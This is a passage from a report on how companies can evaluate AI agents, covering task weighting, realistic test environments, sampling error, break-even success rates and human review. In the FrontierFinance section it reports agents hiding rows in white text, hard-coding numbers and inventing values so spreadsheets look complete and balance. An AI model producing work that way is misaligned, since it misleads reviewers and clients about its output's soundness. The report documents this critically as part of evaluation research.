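Expected success is 69 percent when weighted by number of contracts (0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 30) and 51 percent when weighted by hours (0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 30). The agent will get 69 percent of the contracts right, but those contracts account for only about half of the lawyers' reviewing time. Another company whose suppliers usually insist on their own templates might have the 20/30/50 mix by number of contracts, and the same agent would succeed on only 51 percent of them.

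The weights can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose a second agent succeeds on 75 percent of renewals, 60 percent of new agreements on the company's template and 45 percent of those on the supplier's. It scores lower than the first agent when results are weighted by number of contracts (64.5 percent against 69) but higher when they are weighted by hours (55.5 percent against 51).

A benchmark's overall score gives each domain a weight, even if nobody chose the weights with a particular use in mind. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), in which an agent has to build a working agent for a client, has 35 tasks in banking and six each in airlines, retail and telecoms. Banking therefore has 66 percent of the weight in a simple average over its tasks. The retail tasks are more relevant to a retailer, although six are too few to conclude much from.

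The formula assumes that the agent succeeds at each type of task as often in use as in the test. This assumption fails if the test's examples of a type are unusually hard, as they would be if the lawyers picked the renewals they remembered best. It also fails if the office's files are messier than the test's, or if agents in the test can use software that employees haven't connected.

The assumption can become false after the company starts using the agent. If the lawyers quickly approve the simplest renewals themselves and pass on only the awkward ones, the agent's success on renewals will fall below 90 percent even though the agent hasn't changed. The shares can also shift, because employees who learn that contract reviews take ten minutes may send in contracts that nobody used to review.

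Weighting the results cannot make up for a type of work that is missing from the test. If an agent is expected to succeed on 69 percent of tasks of the types tested, but 20 percent of its future work is of an untested type, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 55 to 75 percent.

How tasks are divided into types also matters. 机器之心's *AI Agent为什么总是不稳定？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports results from LiveClawBench, a 134-task test of personal assistants developed by Samsung and several universities. Among the strongest models, a task's domain explained about 9.6 percent of the variation in scores. The factors that made a task difficult, such as having to use several services or work out an unstated goal, explained about 18.6 percent.

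A company should therefore probably sort its contracts by features like whose template they use and how many amendments they have, rather than by the department that sent them. The evidence is limited, because most of the variation remained unexplained either way and a longer list of features can explain more by chance.

### What the environment has to include

Even a perfect sample of contracts gives misleading results if the agent reviews them under unrealistic conditions. Clutter is the most obvious feature of office work to reproduce. In one RealReplicaBench task, a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails and must choose a supplier of laptop stands the same day. The requirements are scattered over ten emails, and the quantity changes along the way. Some suppliers write from several addresses, and some companies have almost the same name. Three emails that appear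 fraudulent ask for payments to go to a new bank account.

However, designers can easily misjudge what realistic clutter looks like. Brand and Burnham say they can't tell how realistic the deliberately messy folders in APEX-Agents are. Agents may find it easy to ignore random files about unrelated clients, but not an outdated copy of the right policy. A company can avoid guessing by copying the folder as it was on the day a contract arrived.

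Company rules are harder to see because employees follow many of them without looking them up. A contract might comply with all 12 rules in the policy but still need the finance director's approval because it is worth more than $500,000. According to Brand and Burnham, tasks in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index are cut off from a company's general policies and strategy. *CRM-Agent-Bench* includes more of this context. Some of its 555 tasks contain requests that the agent should refuse under company policy, and others test whether the agent damages records it had no reason to touch.

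During testing, the agent should also use the software it will work with later, or a close copy. RealReplicaBench reproduces web pages, a command line, programming interfaces, files and the records behind them, according to *拒绝「差不多」，电商模型测评迎来「最严厉的父亲」* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase. An agent can then act and see how the system has changed. Copies tend to work more reliably than the original software, though. In ten of its 53 tasks, τ^τ-Bench puts faults into the client's software that the agent has to discover.

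Most benchmarks leave out interaction with other people. The instructions in APEX-Agents tell agents that they can't ask for help or clarification, and each task in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also consists of a single request and a single result. This format suits work that normally arrives with all the necessary information, but not a contract review in which the right answer depends on what the sales team promised, because the test can't distinguish an agent that would have asked from one that would have guessed.

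Some tasks in τ^τ-Bench keep part of the requirements out of the files, so the agent can learn them only by interviewing a simulated client. A company could do something similar by writing down what the sales manager knows about each contract and having a language model answer the agent's questions from those notes. It should compare some of the model's answers with the real manager's. If the model always replies at once with everything the agent needs, the test will be too easy.

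Finally, tests should reproduce changes that happen while the agent is working, such as prices moving, suppliers running out of stock and colleagues editing documents. In *E-Commerce Bench*, an agent runs several online shops for a simulated year with promotions, natural disasters and supply problems. The events and the customers' behaviour follow fixed rules, so every agent faces the same market. How much change a test needs depends on the work. Contract terms rarely change during a ten-minute review, but an agent that manages advertising has to handle new data every day.

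### Realism, cost, privacy and repeatability

Realistic environments take a lot of work to build. In APEX-Agents, teams of professionals spent days acting out each project before anyone could write a task. Running the agent is usually cheaper. A leading agent costs about $3 to $10 per task in *Agents' Last Exam*, so running 100 tasks three times each would cost about $900 to $3,000.

A company that tests agents on its own past work can save much of the effort, because the files exist and a lawyer has already reviewed each contract. That review can serve as a draft answer key, though the lawyer may have missed something. Vidgen and colleagues had independent experts redo 96 of their tasks, which had already gone through several rounds of review, and found minor problems in 10 percent of them. In the example above, a lawyer takes 2.5 hours per contract on average, so having a second lawyer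 redo 20 of 100 test contracts would take about 50 hours.

Privacy can conflict with realism more directly. CRM-Agent-Bench uses only invented records, and DuMateBench uses real sessions screened for private information. Brand and Burnham point out that removing personal and proprietary details may simplify the data. In Dana's task, for example, the agent has to compare factory addresses, phone numbers and the names on bank accounts to tell which quotes come from the same supplier. Screening would normally delete these details, making the task impossible, or trivial if the designer replaced them with "Supplier A" and "Supplier B".

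Replacing each name or number with an invented one, and using the same replacement throughout the files, preserves more of the task's difficulty. A company that tests inside its own systems doesn't need to replace the data, provided its agreement with the AI provider allows the provider to process it.

Live data makes a test realistic but hard to repeat. Brand and Burnham found that more than half of GDPval's tasks involve research and rely on the web. By February 2026, two of the public tasks depended on pages that were no longer accessible. About 5 percent were set at a time that had already passed, such as a request for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A newer agent may find such a task easier because it can look up what happened.

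*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of how well agents serve different users, dropped 12 tasks on live websites because the sites blocked automated access or didn't load. Copies of websites are more dependable, but they can fail too, and three more tasks were dropped because the server hosting one of the copies couldn't be reached.

Vidgen and colleagues switched off web search to keep their evaluation repeatable. They put every file the agent needs into the project folder, so the agent never has to realise that the answer lies elsewhere.

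A company can compare agents on tasks in a frozen environment, then run the best one on a smaller set with live systems, under supervision and without permission to send anything. If that agent succeeds on 70 percent of the frozen tasks but only 45 percent of similar live ones, the frozen environment is probably missing something important, and the transcripts may show what.

### How well existing benchmarks suit a particular use

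Government agencies especially need representative tests because they must follow legal procedures and treat people equally. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues searched for benchmarks these agencies could rely on. They based their criteria on public administration research and had a language model check 1,304 papers against them.

Their definition of realism covers the whole set of tasks as well as each task. The tasks should occur in the same proportions as in the real work, with no steps missing. They note that public servants spend only a small part of their time making decisions. Studies of failed government systems, such as the one behind the Dutch benefits scandal, often find that the designers concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it.

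| Criterion, added to those above it | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Presents a benchmark | 640 |
| Tests agents | 518 |
| Uses realistic tasks | 308 |
| Connects tasks into a process | 94 |
| Covers public-sector work | 8 |
| Reports both cost and fairness | 0 |

The exact numbers are uncertain. Among papers that the researchers also rated, the language model labelled 64 percent as realistic and the researchers 47 percent, so the true number of realistic papers may be lower than 308. The model also identified public-sector work less often than the researchers did, so it may have missed some suitable benchmarks. The result of zero is more certain, because only one of the 518 agent benchmarks, on any subject, reported both cost and fairness.

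For a private company, the fact that no benchmark met every requirement matters less than how few met the earlier ones. A company reviewing contracts may not need a fairness measure, but it does need realistic tasks that depend on each other. Only 94 of the 518 benchmarks had them, even by the model's count, which errs high. Requiring that the tasks also come from a particular sector left almost none. A company with its own policies, templates and software should expect to build at least part of its test itself.

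The *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, also advises organisations to demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to those in which they will use it. The EU's AI Act requires testing for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and in assessing people's creditworthiness. A system used for ordinary reviews of supplier contracts would not normally count as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to the intended purpose, using data that take account of the setting in which people will use the system. Neither document specifies how to sample tasks, so a company that follows them still has to work out which tasks its agent will do and how often.

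## Deciding from the results: sampling error, the cost of mistakes and human checking

A company that has tested an agent on a sample of its work has a success rate for each type of task. Before acting on these rates, it needs to know how much of the difference between them could be due to chance and how high a rate has to be for the agent to be worth using.

### How large a gap chance can produce

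In the January results for APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 completed 27.3 percent of the banking tasks and 22.7 percent of the consulting tasks. Each profession has 160 tasks, and a different 160 would have given somewhat different rates. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, on n₁ and n₂ tasks, it is:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

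The standard error of the gap between banking and consulting is 4.8 points, slightly more than the gap of 4.6 points. The 95 percent interval for the true gap extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 5 points in favour of consulting to 14 points in favour of banking.

Six of the eight models did better in banking than in consulting, but this is weaker evidence of a difference between the domains than it seems, because all eight attempted the same tasks. An unusually hard set of consulting tasks would have lowered all their scores.

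The formula assumes one attempt per task. Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task, which averages out some of the luck in single attempts. Judging by the interval they give for GPT-5.2's overall score, this reduces the standard error of the gap to about 4.1 points. Even unlimited attempts would reduce it only to about 4.0, because the remaining error comes from which tasks are in the test.

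A more serious problem is that tasks from the same simulated project aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands the project's files may fail many of them. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance (the square of the standard error):

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per project and ρ is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same project. The tasks count as independent if ρ is 0, and each project counts as a single task if ρ is 1. With 16 tasks per project and a ρ of 0.1 (an invented figure), the design effect is 2.5, so the 160 banking tasks give as much information as 64 independent ones. The standard error of the gap between banking and consulting would then be about 7.5 points for single attempts.

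Vidgen and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling individual tasks, which ignores this effect. The effect can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error for a reading test with several questions about each passage was about three times the one that treated the questions as independent. For another reading test, the difference was only 10 percent.

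A gap between two agents is easier to establish than a gap between two domains. On all 480 tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 23.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 18.4 percent. This gap is also 4.6 points, and Vidgen and colleagues found it statistically significant. The comparison used more tasks, and both agents attempted the same ones. Tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other, so much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out. If the two agents' results have a correlation of 0.5, using the same tasks halves the variance of the difference, which has the same effect as doubling the number of tasks. A comparison between banking and consulting doesn't have this advantage because the two domains have no tasks in common.

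A company can work out in advance how many tasks it needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number per domain is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 25 percent success rate from a 35 percent one takes about 325 independent tasks per domain, or more than 800 with a design effect of 2.5. Detecting a gap as small as the one between banking and consulting would take nearly 1,400 independent tasks per profession.

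Comparing many domains also increases the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. Ten domains make 45 pairs, and if the agent were equally good at all ten, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the 5 percent level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates sample sizes and adjusts results for the number of comparisons.

### What five tasks can show

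Results for single occupations often rest on very few tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model GLM 5.2 on GDPval's 220 public tasks, five for each occupation. An LLM judge compared each result with a professional's. Counting ties as successes, the model succeeded on three of the five lawyers' tasks, or 60 percent.

The usual formula for a 95 percent interval gives 17 to 103 percent, which is impossible. For recreation workers, where the model succeeded on all five tasks, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if five tasks had proved that it never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals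 or the Wilson interval, which is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For three successes in five, this gives an interval of 23 to 88 percent, so GLM 5.2 may fail most legal tasks of this kind or succeed at the large majority of them. For five successes in five, the interval is 57 to 100 percent.

The model succeeded on 128 of the study's 220 tasks, or 58 percent, with rates for individual occupations ranging from 20 to 100 percent. Some of this spread may be due to chance rather than to the model being better at some jobs than others. The table shows the spread that chance alone would produce if the model's true success rate were 58 percent in every occupation.

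| Successes out of five | Occupations in the study | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 15 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.9 |

The match is almost perfect. The occupations probably do differ, but five tasks are too few to reveal even fairly large differences, so a ranking based on these results would be mostly noise.

### Repeated runs and partial pooling

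Running the agent again on the same tasks shows how much of a result is due to luck in individual attempts. When Zeinali and colleagues ran GLM 5.2 twice on each of the 220 tasks, the verdict changed on 22 percent of them. At that rate, a second run of the five legal tasks would typically change about one verdict, moving the score to 40 or 80 percent.

Repeated runs can't replace new tasks, however. Running five tasks eight times each produces 40 results but covers only five tasks. Miller calculates the benefit of repeated runs for a test where the agent's success rates on the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running each task a second time reduces the variance of the score by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks takes the same number of runs as running each task twice, but halves the variance. Writing new tasks takes more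 work than repeating old ones, though, and only repeated runs show which tasks the agent completes reliably. An agent that always succeeds on the same half of the tasks is more useful than one that succeeds half the time on every task, because the company can assign it only those tasks.

Partial pooling gets more out of small samples by combining a domain's own result with the average over all domains:

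estimate = w × domain's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

The weight w is τ² ÷ (τ² + s²), where τ is the typical size of the true differences between domains and s is the standard error of the domain's raw rate. With five tasks, s is about 22 points. If τ is 10 points, w is 0.17, so the estimate for recreation workers falls from 100 to 65 percent and the one for order clerks rises from 20 to 52 percent. With 160 tasks per occupation, w would be 0.87 and the estimates would stay close to the raw rates.

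*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses partial pooling to analyse more than 30,000 runs from 22 agent benchmarks, many of which tested each model in only a few harnesses. *HSPR* (2026) applies a similar idea to software tasks. It estimates an agent's full-benchmark score from a few runs, using earlier agents' results to identify tasks that behave alike.

Partial pooling is more accurate on average but can be badly wrong for an unusual domain. If an agent is terrible at tax law and fails all five tasks it attempts, its estimated success rate would still be 48 percent under the same assumptions. Where failures are expensive, a company should test more tasks before relying on a pooled estimate.

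### How high the success rate has to be

Suppose nobody checks the agent's work. Each success brings a benefit B, such as the value of the time an employee saves, and each failure causes a loss L. With a success rate of p, the average gain per task is pB − (1 − p)L. The agent breaks even when:

p = L ÷ (B + L)

In a hypothetical case where each success is worth $100, an agent has to succeed about 33 percent of the time to break even if each failure costs $50, and about 95 percent of the time if each failure costs $2,000.

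The domain with the higher success rate may be the worse one to automate if its failures cost more. If each success earns $100 in both domains, an agent that succeeds on 40 percent of its advertising drafts earns an average of $10 per draft when each failure costs $50. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its contract reviews loses an average of $110 per contract when each failure costs $2,000.

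L is an average, so a few very bad failures can raise it sharply. If nine failures in ten cost $50 and the tenth costs $20,000, the average is $2,045. A company therefore has to know how severe failures are as well as how common, but severe failures may be rare, which makes them hard to measure. An agent that makes no severe mistakes in 100 test tasks could still make one in as many as 3 percent of future tasks. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent tasks without a severe mistake.

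The company should also compare the break-even rate with the lower end of the interval. An agent that succeeds on 96 of 100 test tasks seems to exceed a break-even rate of 95 percent, but its true success rate could be as low as 90 percent, and the company would then lose $110 per task.

### Paying for attempts that fail

The agent's own running cost, c, raises the break-even rate to (L + c) ÷ (B + L). Until recently this cost was often small enough to ignore, but it can be substantial for long legal tasks. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, May 2026), the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, met every criterion on 7.1 percent of a private set of tasks resembling Harvey's public benchmark. Each task took about 22 minutes and cost about $50.90. If c is $50.90, B is $100 and L is $50, including the running cost raises the break-even rate from 33 to 67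 percent.

GPT-5.5 cost about a third as much per task as Opus 4.7 but passed only 2.1 percent of tasks. Opus 4.7 therefore cost slightly less per complete result, about $720 compared with about $800 for GPT-5.5. This comparison assumes that someone can identify the complete results, which in legal work means checking every result.

Limits on money and time can change which agent is best. A budget of $40 per task or a deadline of 15 minutes would rule out Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned a draft in under six minutes, but only 0.8 percent of its drafts met every criterion.

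Grupen and colleagues also found that Opus 4.7 led in corporate transactions and funds, GPT-5.5 in regulated industries and emerging companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in privacy, tax and work for private clients. They conclude that law firms will need several models. This may be right, but an agent can easily lead by chance when agents pass so few tasks. For example, the difference between passing seven of 100 tasks and passing two would not be statistically significant. The conclusion also suits Harvey, which sells legal software built on other companies' models.

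These pass rates are out of date, since Gemini 4 Argon scored 27.4 percent on Harvey's tasks in Mercor's November figures. They also lack a human baseline, and lawyers might fail many of the same tasks if they had to meet every criterion.

### What human review is worth

A company can have someone check each result before using it. Suppose a review costs r and catches a share d of the failures, and the reviewer never rejects good work. A failure that the reviewer catches brings no benefit but does no harm. The average gain per task is then:

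pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − r

The table shows this gain for an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time, with a benefit of $100 per success and a review that costs $30.

| Checking | Failure costs $50 | Failure costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | +$70 | −$320 |
| Review catches 70% of failures | +$47 | −$70 |
| Review catches 90% of failures | +$49 | +$10 |

Human review wastes money when the agent's failures cost little, but when failures are expensive, whether the agent is worth using depends on the share of them that reviewers catch. Companies rarely measure this share, though they could do it by planting known errors in some of the agent's work and counting how many the reviewers find.

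Checking an agent's output thoroughly sometimes takes almost as much work as doing the task without the agent. For example, to make sure that the agent missed nothing in a contract, a reviewer has to read all of it.

### When redoing the work is faster than correcting it

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with professionals on building financial models, the spreadsheets that banks use to value companies and plan acquisitions. Experts graded ten of the benchmark's 25 tasks, spending more than 2.5 hours on each.

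| | Average score | Hours per task | Models faster to rebuild than to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 0.97 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 0.71 | 6 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 scored about four fifths as high as the experts, but more than half of its spreadsheets had such serious faults that an expert would have done better to start again. Both agents often typed in fixed numbers where a spreadsheet needs formulas, so the results looked complete but wouldn't update when an assumption changed. One agent imitated a built-in spreadsheet function with about 88 hidden rows in white text. In other cases, agents invented values to make a balance sheet balance.

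Errors like these lower the quality of the work and are also caught less often, because a hurried reviewer looks for a balance sheet that balances. The graders had rubrics with up to 140 criteria, but an LLM judge with the same rubrics still gave agents higher scores than the experts did.

Even so, the agents might save time. If an expert needed 2.5 hours to review each spreadsheet and five hours (an invented figure) to correct a usable one, the average task would take about 10 expert hours with GPT-5.4 and 15.5 with Opus 4.6, including time to rebuild the unusable ones. Both are less than the 18.3 hours an expert needs without an agent. The saving disappears if the reviewer misses a fault that leads a client to pay too much for a company.

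Ten tasks are also too few to be sure that the experts were better than GPT-5.4. They did better on seven of the ten, but the 95 percent interval for the average difference runs from about 2 points in GPT-5.4's favour to 14 points in the experts' favour. Their lead over Opus 4.6 is clearer, with an interval of about 5 to 26 points.

### Choosing a human baseline

The experts scored 77.2 percent, so 100 percent is often the wrong standard for an agent. Krumdick and colleagues found that the experts' spreadsheets worked properly but sometimes relied on simplistic forecasts. A company that rejected every agent scoring below 90 percent would be holding agents to a higher standard than its own staff.

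The right baseline depends on how people work now. Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with professionals working alone and with professionals who used AI. The model matched or beat the professionals who used AI only about half as often as it did those working alone. The professionals who used AI also took about 23 percent less time. If employees already use an AI assistant, a comparison with unaided experts exaggerates what the company would gain from an agent.

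Companies should also time people instead of asking how long the work takes. For the 96 APEX-Agents tasks that experts redid from scratch, the estimated average was 1.70 hours and the actual average was 1.37. In FrontierFinance the estimate was too low, at 12.5 hours compared with an actual time of 18.3. Errors this large would carry over directly to the benefit B.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

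If an agent's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, people can review only the cases where it is unsure. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 agents on 750 medical audits. In one type of case, the agent had to determine from a patient's records whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Cases below a certain confidence would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole system is:

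R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases the agent handles alone, a is its success rate on those cases, and h is the clinicians' success rate on the rest.

The researchers chose each agent's confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound for R was at least 76 percent.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A hospital with 10,000 audits a year would have to review 960 more of them with GPT-5.4, a difference that an accuracy leaderboard would not show.

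GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least review, at 10.9 percent of cases, but it didn't qualify. Its estimated reliability was 76.2 percent, and the lower bound of 72.5 percent was too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, too few for a useful threshold, and qualified only by sending every case to a clinician.

No clinicians took part in these tests. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90 percent of the reviewed cases right, which may be too optimistic if the agents refer the hardest cases to them. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if clinicians got only 68 percent right, but GPT-5.4 would need 81 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna 89. The assumption also limited every system's reliability to 90 percent at most. Many hospitals would consider 76 percent far too low. A company that tried this with contracts would have to measure how often its lawyers are right about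 the contracts the agent flags as doubtful.

### What a report should show

A useful report gives a separate result for each type of task, with an interval, a human baseline and a count of severe failures. The table shows an example for the software company's contracts, with invented results for 40 contracts of each type. Here, a severe failure means that the agent misses a cap on the supplier's liability.

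| Type of contract | Agent succeeded | 95% interval | Lawyers succeeded | Agent's severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 36 of 40 (90%) | 77–96% | 38 of 40 | 0 |
| New, on the company's template | 24 of 40 (60%) | 45–74% | 37 of 40 | 2 |
| New, on the supplier's template | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18–45% | 34 of 40 | 9 |

The company could let the agent review renewals first, with a lawyer checking its work. The agent did nearly as well as the lawyers on renewals, but the test included only 40 of them, so its true rate of severe failures could still be about 7 percent. On suppliers' templates it missed the liability cap in almost a quarter of the contracts, so lawyers should keep reviewing those themselves. The company could not have reached either conclusion from the overall success rate of 60 percent alone.

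The report should also give the cost and time per task, the review policy and the exact versions of the model and harness. Chatrath and colleagues point out that evaluators only need to redo the calculation when review costs change, but need to run a new test after a significant change to the agent, its tools or the work.

A single average success rate is enough when a company has to make one decision for all of its work, the test has the same mix of tasks as that work, and failures do about the same harm whatever the task. A company choosing one general assistant for all its staff might be in this position if employees check everything they use.

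An average over varied tasks is also useful for ranking models. Hardy and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in models' scores reflects lasting differences between models rather than the particular tasks, benchmarks and harnesses used. With the same total number of tasks, that share rises from about 44 percent with one benchmark to 75 percent with nine. To rank agents more cheaply, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends testing new agents only on tasks of medium difficulty, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails do little to distinguish them.

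A ranking of models may not hold in a different harness, and adding tasks does little to fix this. Hardy and colleagues found that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents, each with a fixed model and harness, were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. A company should therefore compare agents in the harnesses it would use.
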